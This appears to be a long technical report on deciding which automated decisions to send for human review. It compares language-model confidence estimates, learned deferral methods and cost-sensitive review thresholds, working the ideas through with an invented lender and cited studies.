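Asking the model how sure it is takes the least compute, but many models report nearly the same confidence every time. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested five models on questions about tables, and four of them stated an average confidence of 95% to 99%. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that handle images and text, and 80.7% of usable responses gave the maximum confidence whether or not the answer was right.

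### Which scores rank errors well

Studies usually measure ranking by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

For models that answer directly, agreement across samples tends to be the best measure of uncertainty. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 methods on four small models in this setting. Two methods that compare the meanings of repeated answers ranked highest overall, followed by the probability of the whole answer and then by methods that ask the model to assess itself. Results varied widely by task. With the smallest Qwen3 model, one of the two leading methods had an AUROC of 0.70 on trivia questions but 0.46, slightly worse than chance, on school mathematics problems.

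The ranking of the two signals changes for reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three of these models on 17 tasks. A single stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.71 in mathematics, 0.74 in other sciences and 0.69 in the humanities. Agreement between two answers did slightly worse in mathematics and clearly worse elsewhere, possibly because a reasoning model tries and discards several solutions in one run, so a second run adds less information. Averaging the two signals over two runs raised the figures to 0.84, 0.80 and 0.75, higher than either signal reached alone with eight runs.

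Results for commercial models are just as mixed. In one comparison in *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.85, against 0.75 for agreement across ten answers. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreement scored slightly higher than stated confidence. In the paper's other two comparisons, stated confidence scored between 0.62 and 0.75 across four models. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.58 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.64 for GPT-5 mini on mathematics. Stated confidence has become informative in some models, but an organisation would have to test it on its own cases before relying on it.

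### Why ranking matters more than calibration

A model that is right 81% of the time and reports 81% confidence in every answer would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help reviewers choose which answers to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a constant score like this to explain why researchers should measure how well scores rank answers separately from calibration. Some of the scores Alves and Vermeersch tested come close to this. In their results below, calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability and the actual accuracy.

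| Source of the score | AUROC | Calibration error | Share automated at 90% accuracy | Share automated at 95% accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scorer trained on the model's internal state | 0.88 | 0.22 | 85.5% | 62.1% |
| Scorer trained on the text of questions and answers (random forest) | 0.80 | 0.30 | 73.1% | 22.7% |
| Token probabilities | 0.80 | 0.11 | 71.8% | 15.4% |
| Separate request to the model to judge its answer | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
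| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The model's stated confidence tied for the best calibration in the study, but it could not be used to automate anything. It took only eight distinct values across all 10,705 answers, most of them close to the model's overall accuracy. The best scorer had three times the calibration error because it was underconfident, but it ranked the answers much better. These results come from one small model, and a stronger model might judge answers far better.

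Poor calibration is also easier to repair. Alves and Vermeersch applied a standard correction that rescales scores without changing their order, and the best scorer's calibration error fell from 0.22 to 0.006. Its AUROC stayed the same because AUROC depends only on that order. Rabanser and Papernot show that, in general, a correction that preserves the order leaves the same cases in the least confident 20%, so reviewers see the same files.

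Calibration matters to an organisation that applies Chow's rule directly, because the rule compares the model's confidence score with the cost of a review. It matters much less if the organisation sets its threshold using held-out data, or reviews the least confident cases until the budget runs out.

AUROC can mislead too, so the curve itself is a better guide. AUROC summarises the whole ranking, while meeting a strict accuracy target depends on the most confident cases. In the table, token probabilities and the text-based scorer have the same AUROC, but at 95% accuracy the text-based scorer automates about 50% more answers. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also warns that a strong AUROC does not ensure reliable performance under strict error limits.

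### When handing over uncertain cases helps

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* sets out when raising the confidence threshold never makes the remaining automated decisions less accurate. The condition is that no band of scores may be more accurate than all the cases above it taken together. Suppose 80 cases score above 0.7 and 90% of them are correct, while 20 cases score between 0.6 and 0.7 and 95% are correct. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 removes the more accurate group, and accuracy falls from 91% to 90%. This cannot happen under a stricter condition, that more confident cases are always at least as likely to be correct as less confident ones.

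When a model assigned 10,000 hospital stays to care pathways, its accuracy rose with its confidence. Across five confidence bands, the share of correct assignments increased at each step, from 23% in the lowest to 94% in the highest. But a model that ranks its outputs well may still be able to automate few of them. This one was right only 35% of the time overall, so a confidence threshold that gave 93% accuracy automated just 3% of cases.

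The clearest failure in the paper involves film ratings. A model predicted how users would rate films, with a confidence score based on how many past ratings it had for the user and the film. The score worked well for new users, where setting aside the least confident quarter of predictions reduced the typical error from 1.057 rating points to 1.012. It worked less well when the model had to predict later ratings from earlier ones, because a long history gave little indication of whose tastes had since changed. Setting aside the least confident tenth reduced the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but setting aside a quarter raised it to 1.035, worse than using every prediction.

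Updating the thresholds with recent data didn't help, because the ranking itself was wrong. Disagreement among five models worked better, reducing the error from 1.024 to 1.001 at the same quarter. The differences are small, and the evidence of failure comes mainly from this one dataset, but the same problem could easily occur elsewhere. For example, a lender whose confidence score depends on the length of an applicant's credit history would be most confident about its long-standing customers. If the largest employer in town closed, a review rule based on that score would skip long-standing customers whose finances had just changed.

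## The case for learning when to hand over

Supporters of learned deferral object to uncertainty-based review because a reviewer may do no better than the model, or even worse, on the cases where the model is least confident. Review corrects errors only where the reviewer is more accurate than the model, so supporters would compare the accuracy of both before handing over a case.

A hypothetical lender has 200 applications and time to review 100. Half come from young people with almost no credit history (type X), and half from owners of small local businesses (type Y), whose accounts an experienced loan officer can read well.

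| Type | Applications | Model is right | Reviewer is right | Effect of a review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 100 | 65% | 60% | Loses 5 points |
| Y | 100 | 75% | 95% | Gains 20 points |

With no review, the lender makes 140 correct decisions. If the model's confidence matches its accuracy, uncertainty-based review sends the officer the type X files, and the total falls to 135. Learned deferral sends the officer the type Y files, and the total rises to 160.

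*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) makes the same point with a skin cancer model that is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. A rule based on confidence would pass these cases to a doctor. If the doctor misses them even more often than the model does, the model should decide despite its low confidence.

They also prove that the two rules coincide when the reviewer is equally reliable on every case. If a loan officer were right 90% of the time on both types, review would add 25 percentage points of accuracy on type X and 15 on type Y, so both rules would send type X for review. Learned deferral is therefore worth the extra effort only if reviewers' accuracy varies between cases and a system can predict how.

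### Training the model and the deferral rule together

A learned deferral system consists of a classifier and a deferral rule, which determines whether the classifier or the reviewer decides each case. To train the system, developers need past cases that include the applicant's data, the correct answer and a reviewer's decision.

Madras and colleagues train both parts on a single loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. For each case it is

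(1 − s) × model's loss + s × (reviewer's loss + charge for a review)

where s is 1 if the system hands the case over and 0 if it keeps it. If an error costs 1, keeping a type Y file costs 0.25 on average and handing it over costs 0.05, so a review is worthwhile if the charge is below 0.20. A type X file costs 0.35 to keep and 0.40 to hand over, so the system should keep it even if reviews are free. During training, a probability replaces the yes-or-no value of s, which lets the system adjust it gradually. The finished system hands over any case where the probability exceeds 50%.

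Joint training lets the classifier specialise. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) describe two groups of cases and a classifier that can only separate answers with a straight line. The reviewer makes no mistakes on the larger group. A classifier trained by itself on both groups fits neither, while a jointly trained one leaves the larger group to the reviewer and fits the smaller. In 200 simulations of a similar problem, the best setting of their method was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than a system whose parts were trained separately.

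Their method treats handing over as one more answer, so a loan system chooses between "approve", "deny" and "hand over". The loss for each case is

−log p(correct answer) − m × log p(hand over)

where p is the share of probability that the system gives to an option, and m is 1 if the reviewer was right and 0 if not. When the reviewer was wrong, training rewards only the correct answer. When the reviewer was right, it rewards both the correct answer and handing over. With enough data, each option's share becomes proportional to how often it would be right. On type X the likelier answer is right 65% of the time, the other answer 35% and the reviewer 60%, and dividing each by their sum of 160% gives the shares below.

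| Option | Share on type X | Share on type Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likelier answer | 40.6% | 38.5% |
| Other answer | 21.9% | 12.8% |
| Hand over | 37.5% | 48.7% |

The system picks the largest share, so it decides type X itself and hands over type Y.

### What "consistent" means, and why the exact problem is hard

The lender cares about the number of wrong decisions, but that number is hard to minimise directly. A small adjustment to a model usually leaves the number unchanged, so it doesn't show how to improve the model. Researchers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss.

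A surrogate is consistent if minimizing it also minimizes the real error rate, given unlimited data and no restrictions on the model's form. Mozannar and Sontag proved that their loss is consistent and that the earlier joint loss, when adapted to more than two answers, is not. When they tested the adapted loss on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the system learned never to hand over. The classifier's loss on its training images shrank towards zero while the reviewer's stayed the same, so keeping every case gave a lower training loss.

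Consistency guarantees less for the restricted models that people use in practice. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) constructed a problem that a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule can solve together without errors. Every earlier method they tried, including the 2020 method, failed to find a good pair.

They also proved that no efficient algorithm can be sure of finding a pair even slightly better than a coin toss unless NP and RP, two classes of computational problems that most experts think are different, are the same. For example, if the reviewer says no to everything, the system says yes only when the deferral rule keeps the case and the classifier says yes. Training then has to place two lines at once, one for each condition, so that both conditions hold for exactly the cases that deserve a yes. Computer scientists already knew this problem was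 hard. Without deferral, an efficient algorithm can find a single perfect line if one exists.

This is a worst-case result, and training can still work well on ordinary data. Mozannar and colleagues give an exact method for moderately sized problems and a new surrogate loss that recovers a perfect pair when one exists. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) developed surrogate losses with a similar guarantee for systems with several reviewers.

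### Adding deferral to an existing model

A simpler option for an organisation that already has a model is to train a second model to estimate the probability that the reviewer would be right, and to hand over a case when that probability exceeds the first model's confidence. This also works with a vendor's model, as long as the vendor supplies usable confidence scores.

Mozannar and Sontag found that the simpler two-step method is often nearly as accurate as joint training. On tweets that might contain hate speech, with a simulated reviewer, joint training reached 92.9% accuracy and the two-step method 92.4%. The gap was much larger when they had only 2,000 training photographs. Joint training then reached 70.1% and the two-step method 62.3%, partly because the two-step method has to train two networks on the same few examples. An organisation therefore loses the most accuracy with the two-step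 method when it has few past cases.

An even simpler version keeps the first model and fits two thresholds to its score, using data on how well the reviewer did. Madras and colleagues tested this too. Because the rule uses only the score, it cannot account for a reviewer being good with business accounts. In their version, the band of scores that goes to the reviewer always includes 50%, so the invented lender could not send type Y, at 75% confidence, without also sending type X, at 65%.

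### Collecting the human decisions

Learned deferral is expensive because it needs human decisions on past cases. It also needs correct answers from a source other than the reviewer. In a chest X-ray example from Mozannar and colleagues, a consensus of three or more radiologists supplies the correct answer, and a different radiologist supplies the decision. If a lender used a loan officer's own decisions as the correct answers, the officer would appear to be right every time, and the system would learn to hand over every case.

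Developers can partly make up for missing human labels by predicting where people make mistakes. Mozannar and Sontag had 50,000 photographs without human labels and another 5,000 labeled by crowdworkers (people who do small tasks online), who were right about 95% of the time. They trained a model on the smaller set to predict human mistakes, applied it to the larger set, and then trained the full system on both. The system's overall accuracy was 96.3%, against 95.1% for the two-step method. But it handed over 48% of the test photographs, compared with 21% for the two-step method, so part of the gain may come from using more than twice as much human work.

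Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, since reviewers tend to make similar mistakes. Pooling makes the data easier to collect, but a model trained this way cannot capture an individual reviewer's strengths.

### When reviewers change

A system trained on last year's decisions can be wrong about this year's reviewers, because staff leave and those who stay learn or get tired. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) notes that standard methods assume a fixed pool of experts, and studies how to learn when the experts vary.

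The review rule may also change how well people perform. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods on chest X-rays, where the rarer class made up 3.2% of the training images. When the methods handed over 10% of all cases, they handed over between 38% and 48% of the rarer class. The highest figure came from a rule that used only the model's confidence, so uncertainty-based review also overrepresents the rarer class in the cases people see.

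They then studied how such a queue affects people. Each of 226 participants sorted 150 pictures of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". Some saw equal numbers of each, while for others one type made up 90% of the queue. Participants did worse on whichever type was more common. They recognised 72% of smooth galaxies in the balanced queue, but only 62% when 90% of the galaxies were smooth. This may be because people expect a mixture and become suspicious after giving the same answer many times in a row. In the lopsided queues, participants who changed their answer after a long run were more likely to be wrong.

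The participants were not experts and got no feedback, so trained loan officers might react differently. Still, the result casts doubt on the method's assumption that reviewers stay equally accurate when the mix of files changes. An officer who was right on 95% of type Y files in a mixed pile might do worse if the system sent only type Y files and nearly all of them deserved approval. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning reviewers that their queue may be lopsided, or accounting for the change in accuracy in the deferral rule.

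### Keeping within the review budget

Without a limit, a learned deferral system can hand over more cases than staff have time for. Mozannar and colleagues train the system with a limit on the share of cases it hands over. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, derive the best rule under such a limit, which is to rank cases by how much human input should reduce the expected loss and hand over the highest-ranked cases until the limit is reached.

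The ranking also shows when to stop early. With time for 50 reviews, the invented lender would send 50 type Y files to reviewers and gain 10 correct decisions. With time for 150, it would send all 100 type Y files and stop there, because each type X review lowers the expected accuracy. A rule that reviews the least confident cases until time runs out would use the remaining 50 reviews as well and make the results worse.

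### Choosing among reviewers and buying information

Most organisations have more than one reviewer. Mao and colleagues give the system a separate option for each expert, with its own cost, so a lender could send business accounts to one officer and suspected fraud to another. An existing model can be one of the experts. More options make training harder, and several recent papers have found that these systems can fit their data poorly even when the loss is consistent. Dividing the work among experts is also a problem, and *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) cites a 2025 method that controls how much each expert gets and handles missing expert decisions.

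*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses both an expert and the extra information to buy for that expert. Suppose a lender must choose between two loan officers, an error costs 1 and a bank statement costs 0.04. Officer A is wrong on 20% of files without the statement and 5% with it, so A's lowest expected cost is 0.09. Officer B is wrong on 12% without it and 11% with it, so B's lowest expected cost is 0.12. B is the better officer unaided, but the lender should choose A and buy the statement. The method had the lowest average loss at every price tested on two datasets, one of them about checking factual claims. But its training requires every expert's unaided answer on every past case, which is expensive when the experts are people rather than other models.

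An organisation can also ask a person to judge one part of a decision. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with about 3,400 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. A language model scored each paper on ten aspects, such as originality, and a second model used those scores to predict the human reviewers' average rating. With only the language model's scores, the typical error was about 0.7 rating points. Adding a human judgement on one well-chosen aspect reduced it to below 0.55. With two GPT models, predictions that used two or three human judgements were about as accurate as those that used all ten. With the less accurate Gemini 2.0 Flash, this took four or five.

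Asking people about the aspects that were most informative about the final rating worked better than asking about those where the language model was likely to disagree with people most. The model can be badly wrong about an aspect that hardly affects the rating. Using the same aspects for every paper also worked better than choosing different ones for each, probably because 3,400 papers were too few to learn a more detailed rule.

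Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract the judgements from complete reviews that people had already written, instead of questioning reviewers. The rating they predicted came from the same reviewers. A person who answers one question without reading the whole paper might give a less useful answer.

### Knowledge the system cannot see

Learned deferral gives each decision to either the model or the reviewer, which can waste the other's information. Pugnana and colleagues illustrate this with four equally likely diagnoses. The model has the patient's vital signs, which narrow the options to two, and the doctor hears the patient's history, which narrows them to a different two. Either one deciding alone is right half the time, and no deferral rule based on the vital signs can do better. The vital signs and the history together identify the diagnosis every time. They therefore propose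 asking the reviewer for information and giving it to a second model, which makes the decision.

Private knowledge also makes it hard to tell when the reviewer is better than the model. Suppose a model is right on 70% of a group of similar applications. A loan officer knows the applicant's employer in a quarter of them, and is right on 95% of those and 50% of the rest. The officer's average is about 61%, so a system without data on which employers the officer knows will hand over none of the applications, and will miss a 25-point gain in accuracy on a quarter of them.

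Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that, in general, a deferral rule cannot avoid this kind of loss when the reviewer uses information that the system lacks. Even when the reviewer has no private information, the rule needs more detail about the reviewer as their expertise becomes more fine-grained. At the extreme, a system might need to predict the reviewer so precisely that it might no longer need them. Learned deferral is therefore easiest to justify when a reviewer's strengths depend on features that the system records, such as the type of business.

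### Do the reviewers' biases carry over?

Critics worry that a system trained on reviewers' decisions will reproduce their prejudices, but this depends partly on where the correct answers come from. If the answers are independent of the reviewers, a prejudiced decision counts as a mistake, and the system learns to hand over fewer cases like it. The system learns to hand over more of them if the answers come from people with the same prejudice, because the decision then counts as correct. Even loan repayment records, which look independent, would not reveal an officer who refuses good borrowers from one group, because applicants who are refused have no loan to repay.

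Madras and colleagues tested learned deferral with simulated reviewers, using real data on criminal defendants and patients. One reviewer was strongly biased against a group. A system that took this bias into account achieved better combinations of accuracy and equal treatment than one that considered only the model's confidence, partly by handing over that group's cases at a different rate from other cases. The researchers made another reviewer unreliable by reversing 30% of its decisions on younger defendants. The system then handed over more of the older defendants' cases and fewer of the younger defendants' cases, and was more accurate than either the model or the reviewer alone.

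Mozannar and Sontag's tweet experiment had a worse result. They measured bias as the gap between the rates at which a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English and other tweets. The classifier alone had a gap of 0.226, and a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate on both groups had a gap of 0.03. When the two-step method combined them, the gap rose to 0.449. With a different reviewer, who was less accurate on the other tweets and had a gap of 0.084, the combined gap was 0.151. Joint training did not produce significantly smaller gaps than the two-step method.

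The combined system can be fairer than the classifier, or less fair than both the classifier and the reviewer, because its fairness depends on which cases each of them decides. These results therefore do not support the claim that the method simply inherits reviewers' biases. An organisation that checks the model and the reviewers separately could miss a serious problem, so it needs to measure errors by group for the whole system. The evidence comes from simulated reviewers, whose errors follow much simpler patterns than human prejudice does.

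The proposed remedies act on the whole system. Madras and colleagues add a penalty to the loss when error rates differ between groups, and also try separate handover thresholds for each group. Mozannar and colleagues show how to make equal error rates a constraint. All three methods need data on each person's group, which a lender may not have. They also need correct answers that the same prejudice has not distorted.

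Handing over cases at different rates for different groups also conflicts with the argument for a right to be heard. If loan officers are prejudiced against one group, the system may reduce errors by sending them fewer of that group's files. Applicants from that group would then be less likely to have a person consider their case, because the lender's staff are prejudiced. A lender that accepts a duty to hear refused applicants would have to retrain or replace those officers instead.

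## When the two kinds of error cost different amounts

A lender that approves a defaulter may lose much of the money it lent, while a lender that refuses a good customer loses only the profit on one loan. Chow's rule with equal costs does not account for this difference. Outcome-based review puts every denial ahead of every approval, however much a mistaken approval might cost. If we assign each kind of error its own cost, we can compare the two rules in dollars.

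### The rule with two prices

Let p be an applicant's default risk, L the loss from a bad loan, and G the profit the lender gives up when it refuses someone who would have repaid. Automatic approval costs pL on average, and automatic denial costs (1 − p)G. The lender should pick whichever is cheaper, and the two are equal when

p = G / (G + L)

This threshold minimizes the expected cost of the decision. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives it for any choice between two options and notes that it can be rational to act on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. If L is $4,000 and G is $1,000, the threshold is 20%, which is what the invented lender uses. An applicant with a 25% risk will probably repay, but on average, three of every four such borrowers would earn the lender a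 total of $3,000 and the fourth would lose it $4,000.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. The cost table for a well-known German loan dataset assigns 5 to approving a defaulter, 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to a correct decision. But a refusal leaves the bank's money unchanged whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so totals from this table do not match the change in the bank's assets. Measuring from the bank's position before the decision is safer. A repaid loan then earns G, a default loses L and a refusal changes nothing. Both methods give the same threshold, and the same savings when comparing two review rules on the same applicants.

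Suppose a review costs r and the reviewer is always right. Review then removes all of the expected loss, so it is worthwhile for an approval when pL is greater than r, and for a denial when (1 − p)G is greater than r. At $100 a review, the lender should check approvals with more than a 2.5% chance of being wrong, but denials only if that chance is above 10%. If only the lender's own costs count, a lower chance of error justifies reviewing an approval than reviewing a denial, which is the opposite of the assumption behind outcome-based review.

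Together, the two conditions give a band of scores from 2.5% to 90%. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) proves that manual review is cheapest between two such limits when the score is calibrated, and that the band disappears if reviews cost too much. For this lender, it disappears once a review costs $800, the expected loss at the threshold.

At the threshold, approving and denying have the same expected loss, and the expected loss of the decision is at its highest. It decreases as scores move away from the threshold in either direction, so any band worth reviewing includes approvals and denials with scores close to the threshold. A rule that reviews only approvals or only denials leaves out part of that band.

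The expected loss falls by $40 for each percentage point that an applicant's risk is below the threshold, but by only $10 for each point above it. Applicants with risks of 10% and 60% therefore have the same expected loss of $400, although the second is four times as far from the threshold. When the two errors have unequal costs, distance from the threshold is a poor guide to which files matter most.

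Doctors face the same choice with diagnostic tests. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, advise testing only when the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. Those thresholds also depend on how reliable and risky the test is, and thresholds for human review should likewise depend on how reliable the reviewer is and what risks the review carries.

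### When the reviewer makes mistakes too

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, set out the rule for a reviewer who is right with probability a. A reviewer's mistake costs as much as the model's, so handing over a case costs

r + (1 − a) × (pL + (1 − p)G)

A person should take the case when this is less than the expected loss from the automatic decision.

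Yu and colleagues tested the rule on the Columbia River, where water above 18°C can harm salmon. A model used weather and river flow to predict whether the water would be too warm each day. The researchers set penalties of 100 for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for an expert's review. If the reviewer is always right, these penalties justify reviewing a "safe" prediction when its chance of being wrong is above 1%, and a "too warm" prediction when that chance is above 33%.

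Such a low cutoff needs very accurate probabilities. A separate model trained to predict errors ranked them slightly better than the first model's own confidence did (AUROC 0.889 against 0.869). But it led to higher costs (0.567 per day against 0.416) and sent 44% of days for review instead of 31%. The separate model had to estimate risks of around 1% from only 1,195 training examples. The invented lender has a similar problem when a review costs $100. Group A's 2% risk is just below the 2.5% cutoff, but if the true risk were 3%, the lender should review 5,000 more files.

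The experiment also shows why an organisation should correct its threshold before it pays for reviews. Simulated reviewers who were right only 70% of the time reduced the daily cost from about 2.6 to 1.6, even though they lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 84.2%. Moving the automatic threshold to fit the costs reduced the daily cost to 0.596 with no reviews. The invented lender would likewise save $750,000 by lowering its threshold from 50% to 20%, because it would stop approving group C.

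An organisation has to estimate *a* from its own records. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes recording whether reviewers corrected an error, accepted an error, changed something that was already right, or passed the case on. A log of corrections alone would make every reviewer look useful because it would omit the errors they accepted or introduced.

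Reviewers also differ. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) simulates a team of nine fraud analysts with different strengths and limited workloads. The system estimates how likely each analyst is to be right on each alert, then assigns the whole batch together to keep the total cost of errors low. On average, it cut that cost by 8.4%. The classifier is trained separately from the deferral rule because a jointly trained one performs worst on the cases it expects to hand over, which is a problem when the analysts who would take them are away.

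### What the invented lender should review

With L at $4,000 and G at $1,000, the 10,000 applications have these expected losses before any review.

| Group | Applications | Default risk | Decision | Expected loss per file | Expected loss for the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5,000 | 2% | Approved | $80 | $400,000 |
| B | 2,500 | 10% | Approved | $400 | $1,000,000 |
| C | 1,500 | 30% | Denied | $700 | $1,050,000 |
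| D | 1,000 | 80% | Denied | $200 | $200,000 |

The lender has time for 2,500 reviews. If it ranks files by expected loss, staff read all of group C and then 1,000 files from group B. Ranking by p(1 − p), a standard measure of uncertainty that peaks when p is 50%, again selects the same files as outcome-based review. Ranking by distance from the threshold again leaves groups B and C tied, so in the table below the lender chooses between them at random. The savings exclude the cost of reviewers' time, which is the same for every rule.

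| Files reviewed | Saving, perfect reviewer | Wrongful denials left | Wrongful approvals left | Saving, reviewer right 90% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All denials, or highest p(1 − p) | $1,250,000 | 0 | 350 | $625,000 |
| Closest to the 20% threshold | $1,281,000 | 594 | 194 | $900,000 |
| Highest expected loss | $1,450,000 | 200 | 250 | $1,035,000 |

Ranking by expected loss saves $200,000 more than reviewing every denial, but it leaves 200 people in group D wrongly refused. Uncertainty-based review does no better here than outcome-based review if it ignores costs, because identifying the expensive approvals in group B requires the cost of each kind of error as well as its probability.

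Group D widens the gap between the rules when the reviewer can make mistakes. The model decides 80% of these applications correctly, so a reviewer who is right 90% of the time halves the errors, from 200 to 100. But 80 of those 100 errors are loans to people who default, which cost $4,000 each, and the other 20 are wrongful denials. Together they cost $340,000, compared with $200,000 without review. To save the lender money on group D, the reviewer has to be right more than 94% of the time, compared with 63% on group C and 69% on group B.

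These figures apply only if all loans are the same size. A loan with a 2% risk of default and a potential loss of $40,000 has an expected loss of $800, which is higher than that of any file in the table. Ranking by expected loss would put that loan first, although the model's predicted chance of repayment is 98%.

### What would justify reviewing every denial

The lender's figure of $1,000 for a wrongful denial covers only its own lost profit. Reviewing group D instead of the 1,000 files from group B would correct 200 wrongful denials but let through 100 more defaults, costing $400,000. The switch is worthwhile if each wrongful denial does more than $2,000 of harm in total. In that case, if the threshold stays at 20%, reviewing all denials is the best use of 2,500 reviews.

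Some evidence suggests that refusing loans harms applicants more than the lender's accounts show. In *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2008) worked with a South African company that made small loans at 200% annual interest. Its loan officers divided rejected applicants into hopeless and marginal cases. A computer then randomly selected some of the marginal applicants for approval, and the officers approved 53% of those selected. Six to twelve months later, the selected applicants were more likely to have kept their jobs, had higher incomes and were less likely to go hungry, though they also reported more stress and depression. Applicants who were turned down again had not simply borrowed elsewhere. The extra loans also appear to have made money, though less than the company's usual loans.

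But the experiment left out the least creditworthy applicants, and the $2,000 figure depends on applicants like those in group D, most of whom would default. Karlan and Zinman's result better supports reviewing group C, which the lender would do anyway if it ranked files by expected loss.

Defaults also do harm that doesn't appear in a lender's accounts, and anyone who counts the hidden harm from refusals should count this too. If a default costs the borrower $4,000 on top of the lender's loss, a wrongful denial has to do $4,000 of harm before group D should be reviewed ahead of group B.

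Once a wrongful denial costs more than about $1,700, the threshold is also too strict, because automatically approving group C costs less than denying it. This makes no difference if the lender has time to review all of C and D and its reviewers make no mistakes, because people then decide every case in both groups. If the lender can't review them all, it could help more good borrowers by changing the threshold. Reviewing all denials therefore makes most sense as a second-best measure, when the lender bases its threshold on its own profits and legislators will require reviews but not riskier lending.

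A second reason to review denials is that reviewers may be better at judging them. A refused applicant has good reason to point out that a debt belongs to someone else, but an approved one has no reason to volunteer bad news. Suppose reviewers are right about 95% of denied files but only 70% of approved ones. A review then saves $605 in group C, $30 in group D and $10 in group B, so the lender should read the denials. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) gives a hint of this pattern in the courts. It compares judges with a risk score used before trial, and finds that the score alone did worse than the judges on false positives, where a defendant is treated as a risk without being one. The judges were preferable if a false positive was about as bad as a missed risk, or worse. But the judges were deciding cases themselves, and people who review a machine's denials may behave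 differently.

The lender may also have good reason to distrust its scores for refused applicants. If group D's true default risk were below 60% instead of 80%, its files would deserve review before group B's. An error of 20 percentage points is large for a model that the lender tests regularly, but less surprising for applicants who never got a loan. Lending to a small random sample of refused applicants would show whether the scores are wrong, and might cost less than reviewing every denial indefinitely.

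If refused applicants have a right to be heard, this arithmetic can't settle which cases to review, but it can show how much honouring that right costs. For this lender the cost is $200,000, or $200 for each applicant in group D, and it roughly doubles if reviewers are right only 90% of the time.

### Who sets the costs

Every threshold implies how bad one kind of error is relative to the other, even if nobody chose that ratio deliberately. A lender that refuses applicants above a 20% risk of default is treating a default as four times as bad as a wrongful denial. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) applies this to emergency triage. It collects language models' referral decisions and their estimates of the chance of a real emergency, then works out how bad a missed emergency would have to be, relative to a needless referral, to explain the decisions. A regulator could calculate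 the ratio implied by a bank's threshold and ask the bank to defend it.

An operator tends to use the costs that fall on itself. Legislators sometimes make the choice instead, and they do not always favour the applicant. US law requires the Social Security Administration to check at least half of the disability claims that state agencies approve, before payments start. People rather than AI make these decisions, but the rule still selects them for review by outcome. In the 2024 fiscal year, staff completed 358,000 reviews at a cost of $74 million, according to the agency's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations*. The agency expects the reviews to reverse only about 1.6% of the decisions, but it estimates lifetime savings to the government, after appeals, of $919 million, or roughly $290,000 for each reversal that stands. A rule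 based only on the chance of error would probably skip most of these claims. The estimate covers only the government's money and does not include any value from finding people whom the state agencies wrongly refused.

When people can't agree on a ratio, analysts can report results for several. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) studies software that decides whether to offer a donated kidney to patients in the usual order or outside it. The paper lists seven cost ratios in advance, from 0.1 to 9, which correspond to thresholds from 91% down to 10%. For the invented lender, trying a range of values shows that it does not need a precise figure for the cost of a wrongful denial. If it keeps its 20% threshold, the best 2,500 files to review are the same for any cost between about $570 and $2,000.

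Lonkar argues that organisations should set their weights and limits before they see any test results. Otherwise a manager who prefers a particular review rule can choose the weights that make that rule score best.

### Combining the two approaches

With a small review budget, the lender can often follow both approaches at once. The 1,500 files with the highest expected loss are all denials from group C. A lender with time for 1,000 reviews could therefore promise to review only denials, starting with those most likely to be wrong, and still avoid as much expected loss as possible. The approaches differ only once reviewers finish group C and have to choose between groups B and D.

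The lender could also review denials on request and spend the rest of its budget by expected loss. At the Medicare Advantage appeal rate, about 290 refused applicants would ask. If groups C and D were equally likely to ask, about 115 of the requests would come from group D and displace files from group B. This would cost the lender about $23,000, far less than the $200,000 for reviewing every denial. Review on request would not help the people in group D who don't ask.

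A third option is to keep a single ranking but assign a higher cost to wrongful denials than the lender does. At $1,500, a file in group D counts for $300 and still ranks below group B's $400. At $2,500, it counts for $500 and ranks above group B. A regulator could set this cost and let the lender do the ranking, but inspectors would then need to check the scores as well as the list of denials.

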